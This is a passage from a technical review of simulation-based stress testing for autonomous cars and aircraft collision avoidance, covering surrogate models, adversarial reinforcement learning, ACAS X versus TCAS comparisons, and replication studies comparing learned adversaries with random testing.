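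Failures were common in these tests, however. If the three percentages describe the same set of tests, about 48% of the tests failed, the tool selected about 39% of the harmless ones, and selection raised the failure rate only from 48% to 65%. With the same error rates on a system that fails once in 1,000 runs, the tool would keep 39% of the cases and 80% of the failures, which would only double the failure rate. Birchler and colleagues also found that a model trained on one driving program did worse on another, and that using only features of the road limits how accurate the predictions can be.

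### Surrogate models that choose each run

A failure predictor is one kind of *surrogate model*, a fast learned model used in place of the simulator. The predictors above learned from existing data before the search began. In *Bayesian optimization*, the algorithm instead updates the surrogate after each simulation and uses it to choose the next case.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar cases have similar outcomes. It predicts a score for every case the simulator hasn't run, along with a standard deviation that is larger for cases far from any earlier run. The tester then needs a rule for choosing between a case that looks dangerous and one whose predicted score is very uncertain.

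For example, the most dangerous run so far may have scored 3.4, where higher is worse. The surrogate predicts 3.5 for case A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2.0 for case B, with a standard deviation of 1. A rule called *probability of improvement* picks the case most likely to beat 3.4. That probability is 84% for A and 8% for B, so the rule always picks A. *Thompson sampling* draws a random score for each case from the surrogate's predictions and picks the case with the highest draw. If the predictions for the two cases are independent, it would pick B about 7% of the time.

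*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules on a program that plans a car's movements on a two-lane highway. The search varied the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead, and the gap between them. The program could fail by driving off the road or by finding no valid plan at the start. To locate the failures, Awasthi and colleagues first ran a full grid of 1,331 combinations, of which 56 ended off the road and 52 had no valid plan.

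Each search began with 15 runs spread over the whole range and could use up to 150 runs. With Thompson sampling, all 20 searches found both kinds of failure. With probability of improvement, 7 of 20 searches missed one kind. Five of those seven used the car's sideways displacement as the score, which helps explain the misses. A car is off the road at 3.5 meters. When the program has no valid plan, the simulation never starts, and the recorded displacement is 1.75 meters, the middle of the lane. This failure therefore gets the same score as a car that drove safely in the middle of its lane.

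Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the method needs one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than the full grid. But a full grid is a weak comparison, because it keeps running after it has found both kinds of failure. Each kind made up about 4% of the grid, so random simulation would find both after about 37 runs on average and would have less than a 1% chance of missing one of them in 150 runs. Searches with Thompson sampling took fewer than 100 runs on average, which doesn't show an advantage over random simulation. The greedier rule missed failures far more often than random simulation would.

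The same problem appeared when the search had six variables, including wind and road friction. Cases without a valid plan made up 3.6% of the six-variable grid, so random simulation would need about 28 runs to find one. One search guided by displacement took 472 runs. Searches were faster and more consistent when they alternated between the two scores, displacement and whether a valid plan existed.

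### Learning only from critical moments

Even when the simulator has to run a case, the adversary doesn't have to learn from all of it. On a highway, most moments are harmless whatever the surrounding cars do. But if the only reward comes at the end of the run, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy for every step, including hundreds that had nothing to do with the crash.

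Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, removed those steps from the training data. Their method works as follows:

1. For each step, it calculates a criticality measure, a deliberately high estimate of the probability that the car under test will crash within a short time, such as one second.
2. It discards every step that the measure marks as uncritical.
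3. It connects the remaining steps, so that each critical step leads directly to the next one.
4. If a run has no critical steps, it discards the whole run.
5. It passes the final reward back along the shortened run and updates the policy only at the critical steps.

In one of the crashes found, a car ahead cut in front of the car under test and forced it to brake. This created an opening for a car behind, which changed lanes 2.8 seconds later and caused the crash. At ten steps per second, 28 uncritical steps lay between the two maneuvers. Removing these steps puts the second maneuver directly after the first, so the learner can connect the cut-in to the crash more easily.

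Removing these steps does not distort what the adversary learns, provided they really were uncritical. If no action at a step can affect whether the car crashes, the adjustments from that step average zero over many runs, but in any single batch they don't cancel exactly, and the remainder is noise. Feng and colleagues prove that removing the steps keeps the average adjustment the same and reduces the variance roughly in proportion to the share of steps removed.

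One test used a simulated three-lane highway, where the adversary controlled the eight vehicles closest to the car under test and earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. The method discarded 80.5% of the runs and 99.3% of the steps. The learning algorithm steadily raised the crash rate when trained on the remaining data, but made no progress when trained on all of it. The simulator still had to run every step, so the saving is that the adversary needs fewer runs before it learns something.

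Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of a thousand to a hundred thousand times on a harder task, estimating a car's crash rate in ordinary traffic. They trained background traffic to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous maneuver only at selected moments, then corrected the estimate for how often such maneuvers really occur. The table compares how many test drives on a three-lane highway are needed to estimate the crash rate with a margin of about 30%.

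| Length of drive | Runs discarded in training | Steps discarded in training | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 91.7% | 99.70% | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| 2 km | 79.9% | 99.81% | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 km | 58.9% | 99.74% | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| 25 km | 8.8% | 99.76% | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |

Nearly every 25-kilometer drive contains at least one critical moment, so the method could discard few whole runs. It still discarded almost all steps, so it also works for long drives.

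The largest speed-ups came from tests in which a real car reacted to simulated traffic on two test tracks. The estimates needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with a calculated figure of more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. None of these counts includes the runs used to train the simulated traffic.

In the 400-meter test on a two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 of every 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and in about 1 of every 310 in the trained traffic. Once training is over, a tester who only wants to find a crash will therefore find the first one about 20,000 times sooner in the trained traffic.

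This depends on recognizing critical steps correctly. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) averages crash risk estimates from several surrogate models and keeps every step with an average above zero. Since the estimates can't be negative, one positive estimate is enough to keep a step. The method still skips a step if every surrogate estimates zero risk but the real system would have crashed.

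### Searching in a crude simulator first

Detailed simulators model the sensors, the physics of the vehicle and the complete driving software, which makes them slow. Crude simulators leave out most of this. A path that causes a collision in the crude simulator may not cause one in the detailed simulator, because the car reacts slightly differently there, but a similar path might.

In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) search for that similar path with the *backward algorithm*, which Salimans and Chen developed in 2018 to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. In their work, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer use a failing path from the crude simulator as the demonstration, and the learner is a neural network that sets the disturbances.

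Training in the detailed simulator starts ten steps before the end of the path, so the network only has to finish a collision that is almost complete. Once it has found a collision, the starting point moves back four steps and the network trains again from there. This continues until the network can cause a collision from the beginning of the run. The network varies its disturbances during training, so it can depart from the original path where the detailed simulator requires it or where it finds a more likely collision.

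Some collisions in the crude simulator are *spurious*, meaning they happen only because the simulator is inaccurate. The algorithm limits the training time at each starting point, and if five starting points in a row produce no collision, it moves on to another path. Early attempts are short because they start near the end of the path, so abandoning a path should take little compute. The published tests don't measure this because the search found a real collision in every test.

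The tests simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and each test simplified the crude simulator in a different way. The table shows how many simulation steps the searches needed to find a collision. The direct search used only the detailed simulator. The last column shows the result when the network kept what it had learned in the crude simulator.

| What the crude simulator simplified | Crude steps | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm, new network | Detailed steps, backward algorithm, pretrained network |
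|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| All values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No smoothing of the car's measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No simulated lidar (laser sensor) | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

The backward algorithm needed between 4.7% and 44.1% of the detailed steps that the direct search did. The crude steps take extra time, but they only have to be moderately faster than the detailed ones for the method to save time overall. In the least favorable case, the third row with a new network, the method saved 26,200 detailed steps and used 112,000 crude ones, so it is faster if a detailed step takes more than 4.3 times as long as a crude one.

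The difference can be much larger than that. Koren and colleagues also ran the method on DriveSim, a commercial simulator from Nvidia, where it found a collision after 4,060 steps. This took ten hours, or about nine seconds per step. They didn't try a direct search on DriveSim, but if one had needed 44,800 steps, as in two of the other tests, it would have taken more than four and a half days.

The pretrained network was faster wherever Koren and colleagues could use it. In other cases, which they don't report in detail, it never found a collision but a new network did. They suspect that the pretrained network had settled on a narrow range of disturbances in the crude simulator and no longer explored enough. They recommend trying the pretrained network first and training a new one if it fails.

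These savings also depend on a simulator that can load a saved state, since replaying each path from the beginning would make the runs long again. The evidence is also limited, because all of the tests used the same traffic situation and a simple driving program, and each result is a single number with no measure of its variation.

### Failures among the skipped cases

A shortcut saves time by focusing the search where failures are expected, so it can miss failures elsewhere. Koren and colleagues warn that some failures in a detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in the crude one. For example, if the crude simulator has no lidar, it can't reproduce a collision caused by the lidar missing a pedestrian. They accept this risk because they want to find one likely and instructive failure rather than all of them.

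A predictor trained on weaker versions of an agent can also miss failures, because the final version can have weaknesses that the earlier ones didn't. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training and found that later versions were not always more reliable. Training can therefore make an agent worse in some situations while improving it in others.

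The predictors can miss even known kinds of failure. When Biagiola and Tonella tested theirs on cases kept out of training, the predictors recognized 17% of the failures in parking, 48% for the humanoid and 12% in driving. Biagiola and Tonella had chosen these predictors mainly for making few false alarms, which suits a search that needs only some failures. A tester who took low ratings as evidence of safety would overlook most of the failures.

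The failures a search finds can also be very similar. In the parking task, Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failing cases by similarity. The best-of-batch method found 13 failures on average, and each time they all fell into a single group. Indago's hill climbing also found 13, but they were spread almost evenly over all the groups. The genetic algorithm found 27, nearly all in one group.

A search that always ran the case with the highest rating overall could repeat the same harmless case forever because of a single error in the predictor. Uesato and colleagues avoid this by drawing a new random set of cases each time and running the one with the highest rating. Smaller sets spread the runs more widely, since the best of 100 random cases usually has a lower rating than the best of 1,000, but the search then takes more runs to find its first failure. To estimate failure probabilities, they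 instead accept each candidate with a probability equal to the square root of its rating. A case rated 0.25 then has a 50% chance of running, and one rated 0.0001 still has a 1% chance.

The predictor can also give high ratings to unfamiliar cases. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues compared each new pose with the 32 most similar ones in the training data and calculated

rating = (b + total weight of the failures) / (2b + total weight of all 32)

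The weights shrink as the poses become less similar, and b is a small number that the network learns. If b is 0.1 and the new pose closely resembles 32 safe ones with a total weight of 20, the rating is about 0.5%. If the new pose resembles nothing in the data, all the weights are close to zero and the rating is 50%, far above the real failure rate. The search therefore tends to try poses unlike those in the data. This doesn't help it find new weaknesses that the agent has developed in familiar poses.

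Uesato and colleagues suggest running random simulations, which don't depend on the predictor, alongside the guided search. If the runs are split evenly, finding a failure at worst takes twice as many runs as with random simulation alone. With the predictor from the first example, which raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 4%, an even split takes about 49 runs to find the first failure, compared with 25 for the guided search alone. If only a tenth of the runs are random, it takes about 28.

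Those random runs guard against a predictor that doesn't work, but they are slow to find the failures that a good predictor misses. In the same example, the predictor rejects 20% of the failures, and a random run has a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing one of these rejected failures. If a tenth of the runs are random, finding the first one takes 50,000 runs on average, compared with 5,000 if every run were random.

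## Tests of an aircraft collision avoidance system

Researchers first tried adaptive stress testing on ACAS X, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and issues an *advisory* about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. An advisory is an instruction to the pilot, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". ACAS X can later reverse an advisory or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute. The version in these tests gave only vertical instructions. If both aircraft carry the system, they exchange messages to avoid sending both pilots in the same direction.

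An advisory to climb takes more than ten seconds to create even the minimum safe vertical separation of 100 feet. The simulated pilots take five seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs about 5.5 seconds to gain 100 feet at the expected acceleration of a quarter of gravity.

### The simulated encounters

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied ACAS X as a sealed program, so the adversary controlled the simulation by choosing random seeds, using a tree search that learned from the scores. Each seed set the pilots' intended change in airspeed, rate of climb or descent, and rate of turn for the next second. A run lasted up to 50 seconds and counted as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which is a near mid-air collision.

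For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues took the pilots' behavior and the starting positions from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar data from across US airspace. They drew the starting positions from a distribution of realistic positions that were likely to lead to a near collision. The results therefore show what can happen once two aircraft are in a dangerous position, but not how often aircraft get into one. The likelihood score does not account for that frequency either, because it covers only what the pilots do after the encounter starts.

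### Near collisions between two aircraft

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 runs for each, and found a near collision in 18. In the other 82, either no near collision was possible from the starting conditions or the search missed one, and the results don't show which. The search therefore succeeded in 18% of the encounters. A near collision was possible in at least that share of them, but 18% is not the failure rate of ACAS X.

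One of the 18 failures unfolded like this:

1. The two aircraft turned toward each other, which shortened the time until they met. Aircraft 1 also changed its vertical speed twice.
2. ACAS X advised aircraft 1 to climb while it was still above aircraft 2.
3. During the five seconds before the pilot reacted, aircraft 1 dropped below aircraft 2.
4. The pilot then obeyed and climbed toward aircraft 2 from below.
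5. ACAS X reversed its advisory, but the pilot needed another three seconds to react and kept following the old one in the meantime.
6. The near collision came 36 seconds into the run.

The advisory suited the aircraft's positions when ACAS X issued it, but not when the pilot acted on it. The fixed delay probably made this failure easier to find, since the adversary could exploit the same five-second gap with every simulated pilot. Real reaction times vary, and a faster pilot might have started climbing before the aircraft crossed.

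Lee and colleagues give this path a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The density is useful for ranking paths from the same search, but it isn't the chance of the encounter happening on a given flight. Any exact sequence of continuous values has a tiny probability, even on an uneventful flight. The density also depends on the units, so measuring turn rates in degrees instead of radians would divide it by about 57 for every turn command in the run.

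Several other near collisions involved behavior that pilots rarely show. In some, the pilot maneuvered hard against the advisory during the reaction delay before obeying it. ACAS X resolved most such cases, and usually only very aggressive maneuvers led to a near collision. In other near collisions, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated toward the other. The simulator probably made these sudden maneuvers too common because it left out the effect of ACAS X's warnings about nearby traffic. Real pilots receive these warnings before an advisory, which makes such blunders less likely.

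ACAS X could guard against sudden maneuvers by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts. Engineers therefore have to weigh a very rare danger against a nuisance that pilots would encounter much more often, and they may be right to leave some failures in this group unfixed.

### A coordination failure among three aircraft

For encounters between three aircraft, Lee and colleagues placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for its center. They set the distances so that the aircraft would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. With 1,000 runs per search, they found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 18% found for two aircraft, because the starting positions were artificial and each search had half as many runs.

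The most instructive failure came from how aircraft coordinate their advisories in pairs. Each pair exchanges messages to decide which aircraft should pass above the other. With three aircraft, A might pass above B and C, while B passes above C. A then climbs and C descends. B gets conflicting messages, so it stays level while A passes above it and C passes below.

The pairs can also form a loop, in which A should pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each aircraft then receives one message to go up and another to go down. In the failures the search found, all three received conflicting messages, and ACAS X gave them the same vertical speed. They flew toward each other without gaining any vertical separation, and in the published example a near collision occurred after 38 seconds.

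The coordination procedure itself caused this failure, which did not require any pilot to fly aggressively. Another three-aircraft failure is less clearly the system's fault. One aircraft was caught between a second below it and a third descending from above, and Lee and colleagues were unsure whether any satisfactory advisory existed.

### What the developers did with the findings

Lee and colleagues belonged to the team validating ACAS X and reported their findings to its developers. The developers already knew that coordination in pairs could fail in this way. Lee and colleagues write that the developers were working on the problem, as was the team behind the older system, TCAS.

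The developers also knew about pilots who maneuver against an advisory and asked for more interesting cases, so later searches added a large penalty for pilots who accelerated heavily against an advisory. A practical advantage of guiding a search with a score is that engineers can direct it away from a kind of failure they already understand.

The results became part of the safety case for ACAS X, which the US standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018 as the successor to TCAS. Lee and colleagues don't name a specific software change that resulted from their work. According to the published record, the work was more useful for explaining how the remaining near collisions happen than for finding unknown defects.

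### Random simulation with the same computing time

Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with random simulation on 100 two-aircraft encounters. They gave both methods the same time on the same laptop, because comparing them by number of runs would ignore the extra computation a tree search needs between runs. The tree search found more near collisions as the time limit increased, while random simulation found none at any limit.

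This shows that the tree search is much better at making a *given* encounter fail. Random simulation could still find near collisions, because a tester can draw a new starting position for every run. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran 5,956,128 encounters from the same radar-based model with a later version of ACAS X and estimated the probability of a near collision at 0.0174%. If this is a simple proportion of the encounters, about 1,000 of them ended in a near collision, or one in every 5,700.

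Judging from the published computing times for the differential tests described below, one run took about 1.8 seconds. At that speed, random simulation with new starting conditions for each run would find a near collision about every three hours on one processor. The 100 tree searches would take about 100 hours and found 18 near collisions, which is more than five hours for each. These estimates are rough, since Lincoln Laboratory may have made different assumptions about sensors and pilots. The tree search also spent part of its time looking for likelier versions of failures it had already found. Even so, random simulation may be competitive when any near collision will do, while the tree search has a clear advantage when the tester wants to know how a particular encounter could go wrong.

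### Searching for failures that TCAS avoids

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS needs to know where the new system does worse than the old one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues adapted the method to this question in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). *Differential adaptive stress testing* runs two simulators side by side, identical except that one contains the system under test and the other contains a *baseline* system for comparison.

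At every step, the adversary picks one seed and sends it to both simulators, so the pilots behave identically as long as the two systems do. Once one system issues an advisory that the other doesn't, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different pilot commands. A near collision in only one simulator can therefore result from both the advisories and how the pilots flew after that point.

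The reward favors a failure in one simulator and safety in the other. R_E is the reward for a failure, and d₁ and d₂ are the miss distances of the system under test and the baseline.

| System under test | Baseline | Total reward for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| fails | safe | R_E + d₂ |
| fails | fails | 0 |
| safe | safe | d₂ − d₁ |
| safe | fails | −R_E − d₁ |

The adversary's score also includes the log-likelihoods of the disturbances in both simulators. The stated aim is to find the most likely path on which only the system under test fails, but the formula doesn't quite achieve this because, among such paths, the score also rises with d₂, the distance by which the baseline avoids a near collision. The log densities of the three published paths on which only ACAS X fails differ by up to about 35 points. If the likelihoods in the two simulators are similar and distances are in feet,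 about 70 feet of extra separation in the baseline simulator would outweigh that difference.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with ACAS X as the system under test and TCAS as the baseline. Each search used 3,000 pairs of runs and took three hours on one processor, for a total of 8,100 processor hours. They kept the ten best paths from each search, or 27,000 in all. The 2020 journal version adds the same experiment with the two systems swapped.

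| | Only ACAS X fails | Only TCAS fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paths returned | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Paths with a near collision | 28 | 39 |
| Starting positions these paths came from | 10 | 22 |

In one of the 28 paths, each aircraft approached the other's altitude at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off. During the five-second reaction delay, they moved at least 700 feet vertically relative to each other and passed through each other's altitude. ACAS X then strengthened its advisories in the original directions, which brought the aircraft back together. TCAS issued no advisory in the same encounter, and the aircraft passed safely.

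In two other published examples, TCAS prevented the near collision because it alerted both aircraft earlier. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. One of the two examples began with the aircraft heading apart but turning toward each other, and Lee and colleagues could not tell how real aircraft would get into that position.

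TCAS had trouble with aircraft at nearly the same altitude. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on, and TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed in altitude, so obeying brought them closer together. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots reacted. The reversed advisories then led to a third crossing and a near collision. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them. Neither system can measure the other aircraft's vertical speed directly, and Lee and colleagues suspect that ACAS X estimated it better.

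### What the counts say about risk

The search found 39.3% more near collisions with TCAS than with ACAS X. Lee and colleagues call it reassuring that random simulation also favored ACAS X. The percentage doesn't measure how much safer ACAS X is, because the adversary chose the pilots' behavior to cause near collisions, the starting positions made near collisions more likely, and each one counts equally, however unlikely it is. The penalty for maneuvering against advisories also removed one kind of failure from the search.

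The 28 and 39 paths are not independent either. Up to ten come from the same search, and several may be slight variations of one near collision. The number of starting positions is a better basis for comparison, and it differs more, at 10 against 22. If each start were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The evidence that TCAS is easier to defeat is therefore suggestive but not strong.

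The counts do show that replacing TCAS involves a trade, because there are encounters that the old system handles and the new one doesn't. Better evidence about the overall risk comes from large sets of random simulations, which Lee and colleagues also report:

| Set of encounters | Number | Near collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-based model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
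| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

In another set of 293,101 encounters, ACAS X also issued 52% fewer alerts. The near-collision rates are per encounter, so calculating the risk per flight hour requires knowing how often such encounters occur. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of encounters, as near collisions were about 100 times as common in the SA01 set as in the other two.

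### Use of ACAS X by 2026

All of these results come from simulations of development versions. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, had still not entered service when the US National Transportation Safety Board published its 2026 report on the 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter in Washington. So nobody could compare the simulated improvements with experience on real flights.

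The delay had more to do with regulation than with the test results. European rules did not recognize ACAS Xa, and according to the NTSB, Boeing and Airbus would not install a system that they couldn't certify for European airspace. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) removed this obstacle by allowing large aircraft to carry ACAS Xa instead of the current version of TCAS. But no rule required airlines to switch, and manufacturers could keep producing TCAS equipment that was already approved. The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, but a later agency presentation lists no certifications under it.

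Bianco writes in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* (2026) that airliners have used the system for years, but he doesn't name an aircraft type or an airline. The NTSB's account is more credible because it explains what held the system back.

After the Washington collision, the NTSB recommended requiring ACAS X on new aircraft of the kinds that must now carry TCAS, and retrofitting it to existing ones. The ALERT Act, according to the House Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill, would instead direct the FAA to set up a committee to develop recommendations for requiring ACAS Xa on these aircraft.

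## Whether a learning adversary beats random search

Tree search beat random simulation in the ACAS X tests, but the comparison kept the starting positions fixed, which put random simulation at a disadvantage. Comparisons on other systems have had problems too. In one, a single software setting accounted for the adversary's whole advantage.

### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, the learning adversary and random search need the same simulator, permitted disturbances, test for failure and budget. The budget can be a number of runs or an amount of computing time. Counting runs leaves out the computation between them, while counting time makes the result depend on the hardware and on how efficiently each method is programmed.

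The adversary's budget should include its training runs. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) describes a small driving simulation in which a trained adversary reached a state worth reviewing in 99.83% of evaluation episodes, compared with 5.17% for random sampling. At that rate, random sampling needs only about 19 episodes on average to reach its first such state. A tester who wants just one would do better with random sampling unless the adversary's training took fewer than about 19 episodes.

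Each method also needs repeated trials. If one run in 1,000 fails, random simulation finds its first failure within 105 runs in a tenth of trials, and needs more than 2,300 runs in another tenth. A single trial per method therefore shows little unless the difference between the methods is very large.

Finally, the adversary should be compared with a strong baseline. Random simulation is the minimum, and a better baseline also uses what the tester already knows, for example by sampling starting positions that often lead to trouble.

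### Failures in a flight management system

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* compared tree search with random simulation and a third method on a program under development at GE Aviation. The program turns a list of waypoints into a flight path made of straight lines and turns. A run counted as a failure if the program's reported length for a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's radius and angle. Each run used a flight plan from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints. The disturbances were the direction and distance from each waypoint to the next, and the wind there.

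The third method was the *cross-entropy method*, which gradually changes the distribution it samples from:

1. It draws a batch of disturbances from a proposal distribution.
2. It keeps the samples that came closest to a failure.
3. It fits the proposal distribution to those samples and draws the next batch from it.

Importance sampling estimates real probabilities from these batches. It weights each run by its real likelihood divided by its likelihood under the proposal. If a gust has a 1% chance in reality and a 20% chance under the proposal, a run with that gust gets a weight of one twentieth. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, notes that the method needs enough runs to fit the distribution accurately and can get stuck in a local minimum.

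Each method had 5,000 runs. The developers' usual approach, which builds routes from a navigation database, served as another baseline.

| Method | Failures | First failure at run | Likelihood of failures, relative to random simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 | 13.1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| Random simulation | 5 | 128 | 1 |
| Navigation database | 0 | – | – |

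(The printed formula for the last column divides one log-likelihood by another, but the values make sense only as ratios of the likelihoods themselves.)

Tree search made the program fail in 88% of runs, compared with 0.1% for random simulation. These rates overstate tree search's advantage, because after about 500 runs it kept returning to failures it had already found, and some of the failures differ only slightly. Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. In a published example from tree search, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the program extended a turn about 3 nautical miles too far. Nobody counted how many different faults the 4,394 failures represent.

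The other columns are weaker evidence. At a failure rate of 0.1%, random simulation needs 1,000 runs on average to find a failure, so finding one at run 128 was lucky. With one trial per method, the gap between run 61 and run 128 means little. The 13-fold difference in likelihood could also be chance. Each flight plan contains 48 random values, so the likelihoods of ordinary random plans vary by a factor of 100 or more, and the average for random simulation is based on five failures.

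The cross-entropy method settled on a local minimum with extremely unlikely routes. Its first proposal placed waypoints an average of 1 nautical mile apart instead of 50, to encourage short distances. Random simulation did not have this adjustment. A tester who suspected that close waypoints caused failures could have drawn more of them at random, and might have found many more than five failures.

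Tree search was clearly the best of these methods at producing variations of a known failure, which helps when developers want the most likely version of that failure. Random simulation would have been enough for a developer who needed only one example to start debugging.

### A driving study and its replication

Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives a simulated car using a camera and lidar. It was then the highest-ranked publicly available program on a leaderboard for the CARLA driving simulator. The adversary had 17 small actions for changing the weather, the light, a pedestrian's movements, and the throttle and steering of the vehicle in front. It tried to make TransFuser violate six requirements, such as staying in lane, not hitting the vehicle in front, and reaching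 the destination on time.

The tool MORLOT uses *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the total reward to expect from each action in each state. MORLOT has a separate table for each requirement. At every step, it follows the table for the unviolated requirement that seems closest to being violated.

Each method ran ten four-hour searches on each of three routes. MORLOT found violations of more of the six requirements than random testing did. If you pick one search by each method at random, the chance that MORLOT's found more is 91% to 99%, depending on the route and counting ties as half. MORLOT caused a collision with the vehicle in front in 22 of its 30 searches, while random testing caused none.

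Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, with 20 searches per method and route. They inspected the published code and found that, with the default setting for detecting violations, random testing counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. In most collisions the distance came close to zero but didn't reach it, so the program failed to record them. MORLOT didn't have this problem because its code also used the simulator's collision sensors.

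Giamattei and colleagues therefore ran random testing both with and without the sensors. The table shows the average number of violations per search.

| Route | MORLOT | Random testing with sensors | Random testing without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT had no measurable advantage once both methods used the sensors. Random testing with sensors hit the vehicle in front about as often as MORLOT did, averaging 1.50, 9.20 and 0.45 collisions per search on the three routes. Random testing without sensors recorded no such collisions in 60 searches. Giamattei and colleagues report that their results for MORLOT and for random testing without sensors match the original ones, which suggests that the original study wrongly ran random testing without the sensors.

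### Why the first learner failed and a second one worked

MORLOT learned almost nothing because its adversary rarely returned to a state it had learned about. Its tables described each state by 19 measurements, including exact positions and speeds, and a tiny change in any of them created a new row. The number of rows grew almost as fast as the number of actions taken.

The way MORLOT chose which requirement to target caused another problem. Once it had violated the easy requirements, it often focused on trying to make the car hit traffic signs and other fixed objects. The reward for this was high because it depended on distance and the car often drove near such objects, but none of the methods ever caused such a collision.

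Giamattei and colleagues then tried a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. The network gives similar estimates for similar states, so it can use what it learned at one position when the car is slightly farther along. They also reduced the task to one requirement, avoiding collisions with the vehicle in front, and ended a run once the car had overtaken that vehicle. Each method again had 20 searches per route, each lasting four hours including training time.

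On the straight and right-turn routes, the deep learner caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004 and 0.003). On the straight route, the learner caused its first collision an hour earlier on average and needed less than half the time to match random testing's collision total. It behaved like random testing for the first 50 minutes, while it was still exploring, so a much shorter test would have shown no benefit.

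On the left turn, however, the adversary caused significantly fewer collisions than random testing. It received a small reward at every step for being close to the car and a reward of 1,000,000 for a collision. Collisions were rare, so it learned to collect the small rewards by turning the vehicle in front back toward the car, which seldom led to a crash. In random testing, the vehicle in front kept going almost straight, because only 4 of the 17 possible actions affected it and random actions mostly canceled out. On this route, that made it hit an obstacle at the start of the curve and block part of the lane, and TransFuser drove into it.

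The old Q-learning method did no better than random testing even on the simplified task, so focusing on one requirement was not enough. The deep learner's advantage seems to come from its neural network. The experiment doesn't show whether a deep learner would beat random testing on all six requirements. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, used deep Q-learning to violate several requirements at once, either by averaging their rewards or by learning a separate value for each. Learning separate values produced more violations, while averaging produced more severe ones, but the study didn't compare either method with random testing.

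Giamattei and colleagues suggest several further changes. The adversary could observe positions relative to the car instead of absolute ones, so that the same situation looks the same anywhere on the road. It could also choose whole maneuvers, such as a lane change, instead of making small steering adjustments at every step. Its reward could be the estimated probability of a collision, which depends on speed and direction as well as distance.

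### Evidence from fuzz testing

*Fuzz testing* finds faults by making many small changes to a program's inputs. When the system under test is a reinforcement learning agent, the input is usually the starting state or the layout of the surroundings. The fuzzer typically keeps a pool of starting states, changes one slightly, and runs the agent from the changed state. If the agent does worse than before, the fuzzer adds the new state to the pool. Such a fuzzer uses past results to choose new tests, but it doesn't set disturbances during a run, learn a policy or look for the most likely failure.

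MDPFuzz, introduced in 2022, also favors starting states that lead to unfamiliar behavior. Its developers compared it with a version without this feature, but not with random testing. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the program overwrote the stored starting states during each run, so later tests could begin from states in which the agent had already failed.

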